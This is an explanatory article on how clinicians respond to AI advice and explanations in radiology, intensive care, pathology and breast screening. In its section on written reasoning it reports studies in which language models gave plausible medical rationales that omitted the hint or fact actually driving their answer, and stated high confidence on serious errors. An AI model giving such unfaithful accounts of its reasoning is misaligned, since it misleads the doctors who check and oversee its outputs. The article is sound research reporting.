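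The team made one biased model by training it to recognise a patient's age and presenting its output as a pneumonia rating. Anyone aged 80 or over got a high rating, whatever the state of their lungs. On one patient's X-ray, the heat map highlighted the bones, because low bone density is a sign of age. The standard model's heat map for a patient who did have pneumonia highlighted part of the lung.

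These heat maps were therefore faithful enough to show the model's fault, and they looked wrong when the output was wrong. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the fault to be obvious and expected participants to notice it and stop relying on the model.

### What happened to their accuracy

Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0 per cent of assessments right (95 per cent confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8).

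| Model | Heat maps | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard | Yes | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | No | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased | Yes | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine assessments with the biased models, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. Most of the loss was in specificity, which falls when clinicians diagnose diseases that patients do not have. A false diagnosis of pneumonia can lead to needless antibiotics while the real cause of the symptoms goes untreated.

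The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost with the biased models, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That range includes slight harm, no effect and recovery of more than half the loss. The trial is strong evidence that heat maps did not restore clinicians to their unaided accuracy, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. With the standard model, the heat-map group gained 1.5 points more than the other group, but the two intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance.

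### Why the heat maps did not restore accuracy

An article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, reports that 66.7 per cent of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they had no reason to look for such bias. Only 31.6 per cent had used clinical decision support before. The heat maps may have helped the third who did know about bias. If the maps had fully restored that group's accuracy and done nothing for everyone else, accuracy would have recovered by about 3.8 points on average, well inside the trial's interval. The overall result therefore can't rule out that training would make heat maps useful.

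Jabbour's explanation is that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". When the ribs are bright on a heat map, the clinician has to guess that the model is responding to bone density, infer that it is estimating age, and conclude that the pneumonia rating is worthless.

A model that is working well can also produce an odd highlight. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of suspicious breast lesions, the heat maps mostly marked the border between a tumour and the surrounding tissue. The radiologists found this unintuitive because they were used to studying the lesion itself. The heat map alone did not improve their accuracy, but combining it with a statement of the model's certainty raised accuracy by 2.8 per cent.

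A third possibility is that clinicians ignored the maps, which is hard to detect in a web survey. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, recorded every click while 92 radiologists read 15 mammograms. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand, and each stayed hidden until a participant opened it. Participants opened the map in 83 per cent of the cases that had one, usually before looking at the AI's suggestion, but errors did not differ significantly between the groups with and without heat maps. Participants were right 78 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28 per cent when it was wrong. No group read the same images without AI, so the wrong advice may not account for the whole gap.

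The results of Jabbour's trial are hard to apply to a hospital ward. The participants were young, with a median age of 34, and they were treating clinicians. Radiologists might have read the maps better. Nobody's health depended on the answers, so participants may have taken less care than they would at a bedside. But Rohan Khera and colleagues argue in an accompanying editorial, quoted by AuntMinnie, that the time pressure of real work would probably make such errors more common.

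The bias was also far cruder than most biases in real products. Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on the trial, gives a more realistic example, in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women and a model learns from their records that women are at lower risk. A heat map of that fault would probably be harder to read than one that highlights the ribs, which makes the failure in the trial more worrying. Because the trial's heat maps were crude, it doesn't show whether a better explanation would have worked, such as a sentence stating that the rating depended mainly on the patient's apparent age.

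### Intensive care doctors and unsafe doses

Doctors can also catch bad advice without help from an explanation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure.

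A screen then showed recommended doses, and the doctor could revise the prescription. The researchers had written the recommendations but presented them as an AI system's. Four were safe and two were dangerous, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Each came with four explanations: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, its predicted effect on mortality, the five facts about the patient that mattered most, and the three past cases that had influenced the system most.

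The researchers asked doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92 per cent for the unsafe ones, but that figure also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. The 29 per cent figure leaves out such requests, which doctors made after 36 per cent of safe recommendations, so 83 against 29 is the fairer comparison.

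This result is much better than Jabbour's, and several features of the study may explain why. The doctors had examined the patient and committed to a dose before they saw the advice. The researchers had also told them that the system had not yet been tested on new patients. Finally, the unsafe doses were extreme, whereas Jabbour's respiratory cases were hard enough that clinicians got about a quarter of the assessments wrong unaided.

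The doctors' caution would look like a bigger drawback if the system made fewer unsafe recommendations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe. At the same rates, doctors would stop about 42 of those and 276 of the 950 safe ones. Some of those 276 stops would do no harm, because the doctor's own dose would also be safe, but a system that staff stopped so often for no safety reason would save them little work.

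*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where the doctors looked, based on usable recordings from eye-tracking glasses for 19 of them. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the increase went to the recommendation. An explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect an effect of this kind.

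The doctors also did not look back more often at the chart or monitor after unsafe advice. They seem to have recognised a dangerous dose from what they already knew, without investigating why the system had recommended it. Every doctor saw all four explanations, so the experiment can't show whether doctors without them would have stopped fewer unsafe doses. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but these ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at them, which shows that opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its use.

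### Adding more explanation

Clinicians who misread a bare heat map might do better with more detail. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast scans as healthy, benign or malignant over five rounds of ten images each. The first round had no AI, and the second gave only the AI's classification. The third added a probability for each class, the fourth marked where the tumour was, and the fifth also divided the marked area into parts of high and low confidence.

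Clinicians were more accurate with each of the four kinds of advice than when working alone. Their estimated accuracy was 73.6 per cent with the bare classification and 74.1 per cent with probabilities, but 66.3 per cent when the display also marked the tumour and 66.8 per cent with the most detailed display. Trust did not differ significantly between the four. Clinicians found the most detailed display harder to understand than the bare classification and took longer over it.

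Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so fatigue or harder images could also have caused the drop in accuracy. When the tumour markings first appeared, accuracy fell by about 7 points, but the clinicians agreed with the AI about as much as before. This suggests that the AI may have been wrong more often on those ten images. The experiment gives developers good reason to test whether an extra layer of explanation helps, but it does not establish that more detailed explanations make doctors less accurate.

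### Annotations that helped non-radiologists

The clearest success in this group comes from Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave 223 physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. On half of the images, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. For 117 specialists in internal or emergency medicine, the arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 per cent. The gain for 106 radiologists was 3.41 per cent and not statistically significant, perhaps because their accuracy was already close to the maximum.

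This gain could be valuable, because doctors without radiology training often read X-rays at night and at weekends. But every suggestion in the experiment was correct, and so were the arrows, which a senior radiologist had placed. The researchers scored a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so a physician who accepted everything without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100 per cent. The result shows that arrows help people accept good advice, but the experiment did not test whether they help people reject bad advice. An earlier experiment with the same cases included wrong suggestions, and physicians often failed to dismiss them.

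*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, since it also used only correct advice.

The people who gain most from an explanation may be the least able to check it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment on skin disease by Xu and colleagues, in which every kind of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that experienced physicians in the same research were better at resisting incorrect advice. The non-radiologists in Gaube's study probably fall between these groups, because they know medicine well but have less training than radiologists in judging whether an arrow on an X-ray is wrong.

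### Why average results hide missed errors

Reviews of such studies give a favourable impression. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image-reading AI. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Decisions improved in 23 of 34, with mixed results in six, no effect in four and harm in one.

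Neither count says much about catching errors. More trust helps patients only when the output is right, and average accuracy can rise while clinicians catch fewer errors, because most studies test a model that is mostly correct. With *a* again for the AI's accuracy, and *c* and *w* for the clinician's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong, an explanation changes joint accuracy by

*a* × (change in *c*) + (1 − *a*) × (change in *w*).

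If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a one-point rise in *c* outweighs any fall in *w* of less than 19 points.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, shows this happening. The AI was right in 75 per cent of trials. When participants saw only the overall advice, they followed 67.8 per cent of the correct advice and overrode 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice. When they also saw explanations and separate advice for each kind of data, they followed 77.4 per cent of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, but they accepted more of it, and because most of it was right, the share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. The same changes in behaviour would raise that share for any model that is right more than about 47 per cent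 of the time.

Jackson and colleagues found the same danger in their review of research on clinicians. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful to performance. In two others, clinicians' trust or understanding fell when the system explained an incorrect output, as a designer would hope.

The count of 23 studies with better decisions also includes improvements that came from the AI rather than its explanations. Ud Din and colleagues include an experiment in which the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent. Elsewhere, their review reports that the AI's prediction alone had already raised accuracy to 87.7 per cent, and that the further 0.8 points from the heat map were not statistically significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing the explanation, 31 per cent became worse.

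The quality of the evidence is a further reason for caution. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60 per cent at high risk of bias. Only four took place in real or nearly real care. In one of these, 45 emergency physicians received accurate predictions with heat maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, but did not change their diagnoses. Another reported better diagnosis across three centres. None of the 51 studies gives good evidence on whether patients did better.

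Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86 per cent of the time, even on cases that it had misclassified. The other appears to be the breast-scan experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues. Ud Din and colleagues treat it as a sign of over-reliance, which is doubtful because clinicians agreed with the AI slightly less with the most detailed display.

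Both successful studies replaced the usual heat map with information that made clinicians compare alternatives. In one, ten clinicians saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent.

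## Written reasoning from language models: two radiology experiments

With a heat map, the clinician has to work out what a highlighted area means. A language model can explain its conclusion in writing, for example that a mass is probably cancer because similar masses have appeared in the liver and spine. A doctor can agree or disagree with that explanation, so written reasoning should be easier to check than a heat map. Two experiments from 2026 tested how radiologists respond to written reasoning, and their results seem to conflict at first.

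### One model's advice in three formats

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 educational cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. A case had about 55 words on the patient and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed each diagnosis in their own words, and the researchers counted only complete diagnoses as correct.

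The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 worked without AI, and the other three saw advice that GPT-4 had written from the same text and images. In those three groups, 24 radiologists saw a diagnosis with at most a brief justification, 30 saw a differential diagnosis (the five most likely conditions in order, with a short comment on each), and 23 saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step written reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

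| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | How often radiologists followed the advice when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Differential | 65% (first item) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Written reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

A gain of 12.2 points amounts to between two and three extra correct diagnoses per radiologist. Accuracy with written reasoning was also 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than with the differential diagnosis (3.2 to 16.3). By comparison, adding heat maps to a standard model's ratings in Jabbour's trial increased their benefit by only 1.5 points.

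### Whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists being able to follow the steps, see where they go wrong and reject the diagnosis. LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where several of the researchers work, added in a press release that short answers and plain lists "can foster misplaced confidence" in the AI.

The last column of the table supports this for lists but not for short answers. Radiologists who read about 190 words of faulty reasoning adopted the wrong diagnosis as often as those who read a short answer of about 60 words. The samples are small. GPT-4 was wrong in four of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning, so the 30.4 per cent comes from 92 decisions by 23 people.

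The differential did badly even though it showed radiologists other possibilities. Its first item was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of others. That can't explain why radiologists would choose the first item when the second was right. The ranking itself may have influenced them.

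If written reasoning was no better than the diagnosis alone at exposing errors, its 7.2-point advantage must have come from radiologists adopting GPT-4's correct diagnoses more often. Based on counts reconstructed from the percentages and group sizes that Spitzer and colleagues published, radiologists did so in 340 of 460 assessments (73.9 per cent) with written reasoning and in 320 of 480 (66.7 per cent) with the diagnosis alone. That 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole advantage.

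In the earlier notation, *a* (the AI's accuracy) rose from 0.75 to 0.80, and *c* (the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right) rose from 0.889 to 0.924. The first change added about 4.4 percentage points to the radiologists' overall accuracy, and the second added about 2.8. The share of all cases in which a radiologist corrected GPT-4, (1 − *a*)*w*, was about the same in both groups.

GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with written reasoning and 15 without, so the rise in *a* amounts to one case and could easily be chance. If it is real, a hospital could get that part of the benefit by having the model write out its reasoning and showing doctors only the diagnosis.

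The rise in *c* means that radiologists accepted good advice more readily. They accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the explanation was faulty (94.0 per cent) as when it was sound (90.8 per cent), so they don't seem to have decided by checking the explanation. However, a doctor who recognises the right diagnosis can ignore a bad explanation for it.

Spitzer and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and, in one analysis, adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were still 1.66 times as high with written reasoning as with the diagnosis alone (1.10 to 2.49), and 2.76 times as high as with the differential (1.91 to 3.99). This is good evidence that the format mattered beyond the model's extra accuracy. But the adjustment doesn't separate accepting right advice from rejecting wrong advice, so it can't confirm their explanation.

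Other adjustments weakened the result. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and text length, the gain from written reasoning fell from 12.2 points to 4.6 over no AI, and from 7.2 to 2.5 over the bare diagnosis. They also repeated the comparison on only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right, or equally wrong, in all three formats. Written reasoning no longer had a significant effect in these cases. Accuracy was 94.0 per cent with written reasoning, 95.8 with the differential, 89.6 with the bare diagnosis and 77.6 without AI.

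Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison drops the cases in which AI made the most difference. It also leaves very few AI errors to catch, because radiologists who were right more than 90% of the time must have been receiving mostly correct advice. The comparison is therefore not evidence for or against their explanation.

The experiment shows that written reasoning can help experienced radiologists use a fairly accurate model. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so being more willing to accept its advice would usually have improved accuracy.

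### Persuasive rationales for wrong diagnoses

Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital exposed readers to many more errors in an experiment published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays and CT, MRI and PET scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a blog post from the imaging company RT Medical, says they read the cases once unaided and once with a model's suggestion and rationale, choosing each time from a list of diagnoses.

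The researchers deliberately used one good model and one poor one. GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of the images and was right in 76 per cent of cases. GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27 per cent. Together, they made 97 wrong suggestions.

The study also graded the quality of each rationale out of five and related the grades to what readers did. With better rationales, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies those odds. If readers accepted 40 per cent of wrong suggestions with poor rationales, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise this to 53 per cent.

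Two of the cases illustrate both effects. A 61-year-old man with diabetes had a cough and breathlessness, and three of five readers first gave a wrong diagnosis. The model suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, and pointed to a ring-shaped pattern on the CT scans and fast-growing cavities. All five readers then correctly chose mucormycosis.

The other patient was a 50-year-old woman with a lump on the front of her chest. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue. Its rationale, which scored four out of five, described a well-defined nodule that extended from the pleura (the lining of the lung) into the space between the ribs and took up the contrast dye strongly and unevenly. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, which can fit the same description.

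Expertise made readers less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. It multiplied the odds of acceptance by 0.54, which in the earlier example would lower acceptance from 40 per cent to about 26 per cent. Readers' confidence in their own judgement also lowered the odds, but by less (a factor of 0.80).

The experiment did not randomize the quality of the rationales, so the figure of 1.71 may overstate the effect of persuasion. A model may write its best arguments for wrong diagnoses that are nearly right, and readers might have accepted those diagnoses even with weaker arguments. The *Radiology* study also had only ten participants, who worked on teaching cases rather than a normal day's list.

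*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) deliberately varied how persuasive explanations were, and its results make the persuasion effect more believable. Explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Average accuracy did not improve, and fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive. This is evidence about persuasion in general, not about radiologists, but it removes the doubt about near misses.

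The findings of the two radiology experiments can be reconciled. In both, participants were more likely to accept correct advice when given more or better reasoning. Song's readers were also more likely to accept wrong advice, but Spitzer's radiologists were not, at least compared with those who saw a short answer. Spitzer's participants had long experience and each saw only four wrong diagnoses with written reasoning, so the experiment could have missed a moderate harmful effect. Song's results suggest that the harm would be greater among trainees and doctors working outside their specialty, who are also the most likely to want the help.

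A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for expertise. Readers in Song's study used the advice better when the model was confident (odds ratio 3.82). But in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested explanations of radiology reports for patients, models reported confidence of at least eight out of ten when making most of their safety-critical errors. The share was 61.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 100 per cent for Grok.

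### How written reasoning can be unfaithful

Neither radiology experiment tested whether the reasoning was faithful. A language model writes a few letters at a time and calculates each piece from the text before it, so only reasoning written before the answer can influence it. In an example from Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's written reasoning starts with the diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that has spread, and then gives the reasons. Those sentences did not lead the model to the diagnosis, although it may have used the same findings in its internal calculation.

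Researchers can test faithfulness much as DeGrave tested the letters on X-rays, by changing the input and watching the output. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, did this with 30 questions from US medical licensing exams. They removed one fact at a time from the description of a patient, asked the model each version 50 times, and estimated the effect of the fact as

effect = Σ P′(*y*) ln[P′(*y*)/P(*y*)]

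where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*, P(*y*) is how often the model gives answer *y* to the full question, and P′(*y*) is how often it does so without the fact. If the fact makes no difference, the effect is zero. If there are two possible answers and removing the fact makes the model's favourite fall from 90 to 60 per cent, the effect is about 0.31.

The researchers then measured how often the model's explanations cited each fact. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the facts' effects and how often they were cited. A score of 1 means the two rise together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, all with wide margins of error.

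In one question, Claude had to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. She had low blood pressure and a slow pulse, was alert on arrival, insisted that she was fat and refused fluids and meals. Her alertness had the largest effect on the answer (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her blood pressure and pulse, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who read the explanations would have been misled about what the answer depended on.

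Newer models have not clearly done better. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. The models had to quote the passage of the question that each step of their reasoning relied on. When the researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again, the answer changed for only about 10 per cent of the steps. In a similar test of six other models, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) found that removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3 per cent of the time.

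These percentages understate how much the steps matter, because a step can contribute to an answer that would stay the same without it. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough, crackling breath sounds and a shadow on the X-ray would keep the diagnosis if someone hid the cough, even though the cough was one of the reasons for it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one passage at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence.

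The same overlap between reasons may explain the most surprising result from Bolla and colleagues. Removing a cited concept changed 21.2 per cent of correct answers but 39.8 per cent of incorrect ones. Models tend to be right on easy questions, where several findings support the same answer, and wrong on close calls, where losing any one finding can change the answer. Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

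Tests with misleading hints provide stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time. Those of GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did, and instead gave medical reasons for an answer that the hint had largely determined.

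A referral letter that suggests the wrong disease might act as this kind of hint, though the experiment did not test referral letters. If it did act as a hint, the model's reasoning would look to the radiologist like independent support for the referring doctor's guess.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. On general reasoning tasks, they found that models mentioned hints far more often when they had room to write more, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. They also showed that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the written steps. The distinction matters to developers, who might fix incomplete reasoning by allowing longer answers, but it matters less to a doctor, who needs to know about the hint in either case.

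### What a reader can check

A rationale can be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, as long as the facts in it are true and support the diagnosis. How much a reader can confirm depends on the kind of claim.

Facts from the patient's record are the easiest to check. In the melanoma example, GPT-4 titled one step "Pathological Confirmation" and wrote that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. The case description gives no result from that tissue, so a reader who checked it would find no confirmation. The diagnosis was still correct, so a reader who rejected it because of the false step would have been wrong.

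This check was quick because the case description was only about 70 words long. A real record can contain years of notes, and a busy doctor can check a cited blood result only if the software shows where it came from. Claims about images, such as that a nodule takes up dye unevenly, are even harder to check because the reader has to look at the scan and recognise the pattern. GPT-5 had an advantage here in Song's study because a radiologist had already described the findings it used.

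Language models make more errors in interpreting facts than in reporting them, so even a thorough fact check will miss many errors. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the models were 98 per cent accurate on factual tasks and 82 per cent accurate on interpretive ones. The features the model cited for synovial sarcoma may all have been visible on the woman's scan. To reject the diagnosis, a reader had to know which other tumour could look similar and which findings would distinguish the two. A reader must also search the record for evidence against the diagnosis, since a persuasive rationale may leave it out.

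A doctor cannot tell what caused a model's answer by reading its rationale. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be correct and complete without having produced the answer it accompanies. As with heat maps, finding the cause requires rerunning the model on altered inputs, which a doctor on a ward usually cannot do. This is a minor problem when the doctor can judge the diagnosis from the evidence. Otherwise, the model's measured accuracy on similar patients is a better guide to whether the diagnosis is right than the rationale is.

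## Breast screening: misled readers in the laboratory, better detection in a trial

Radiologists have to deal with the cases a model gets wrong, however accurate it is on average. In breast screening experiments, researchers deliberately gave radiologists wrong advice, and the radiologists often followed it. In a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it.

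### Wrong suggestions from a pretend AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale whose main categories run from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system.

The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, much as a run of good results would in a hospital. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

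| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists read between five and six of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the inexperienced ones between two and three. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can lead to a needless biopsy.

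Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged not comparing the results with readings made without AI, so harder images may account for part of the drop. Some of the wrong ratings may also have been harmless, because a radiologist who chooses "suspicious" instead of "highly suggestive of cancer" will still send the patient for a biopsy.

The suggestions were wrong 30 per cent of the time, which makes the results hard to apply to a hospital. At the rates in the table, inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62 per cent of mammograms correctly. If the suggestions were wrong only 5 per cent of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, that would rise to about 77 per cent. But they might check the suggestions less, since complacency tends to grow with a system's reliability.

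The study is also limited because it used a simulated system. A real system makes its mistakes on particular kinds of mammogram, such as those with a faint tumour in dense tissue. Radiologists may find these mistakes easier or harder to notice than the ones researchers planted.

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that three measures could each reduce automation bias: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its outputs, and making users feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of them.

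### The same readers with and without AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a later British study, tested a commercial product and included the missing comparison with unaided reading. Its ten readers came from the National Health Service's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software, which marked suspicious areas and scored them up to 100.

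The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. Working alone, the readers detected a median of 71 per cent of these cancers, or about ten. With the software, they detected 39 per cent, or between five and six. The extra misses were omission errors. The images were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. This makes the study better evidence of automation bias than the larger drop that Dratsch and colleagues found.

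The software's false alarms had the opposite effect. It marked something on the mammograms of 14 women without cancer. Readers correctly cleared 21 per cent of these women when working alone and 39 per cent with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the software marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when working alone, but two did so with the software. The low scores may have reassured readers about areas that had worried them.

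Eye tracking suggested that readers searched slightly less when the software missed a cancer, fixating on 0.44 points a second compared with 0.47 without AI. The difference is small, so readers probably also judged some of what they saw differently.

The researchers chose cases that would reveal the effects of errors. The software was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Another laboratory study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, used an approved system and 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. On average, the radiologists distinguished cancer from healthy tissue better with the AI than without it.

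### Pathologists and the pull of a number

Automation bias can also shift a judgement part of the way towards wrong advice. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience.

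The experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI. The percentage matters because some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates and sends a sample with too few, the test may miss a mutation that should guide treatment. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent.

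They defined automation bias narrowly, as an expert changing a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate led an expert to fix a wrong answer. On this measure the AI misled experts slightly more often than it corrected them, although their estimates moved closer to the truth on average, from about 14 percentage points away to 12.

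The 7 per cent figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The share of wrong AI estimates that misled an expert must therefore be higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who says 24 per cent one week might well say 27 per cent two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

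For anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted an equation to the answers. The final estimate was roughly

0.55 × the expert's own earlier estimate + 0.44 × the AI's estimate.

If an expert first said 20 per cent and the AI said 40, the predicted final answer is about 29 per cent. That is above the 25 per cent threshold, even though the expert rejected most of the AI's advice.

The experts gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The equation probably exaggerates how well they told good advice from bad. An accurate AI estimate and a careful second look both tend towards the true value, so they will agree to some extent even if the expert ignores the AI.

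For half of the images, a countdown gave the experts ten seconds. Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition, with and without the countdown. Time pressure increased the weight the experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. The errors in these cases averaged 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but they were so few and varied so widely that the difference could be due to chance. Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI, as in the mammography experiment.

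### The Swedish screening trial

These experiments measured responses to individual pieces of advice, whereas the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a whole screening programme. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

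In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a product called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Transpara also flagged roughly the top 1 per cent as extra-high risk, and radiologists were to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

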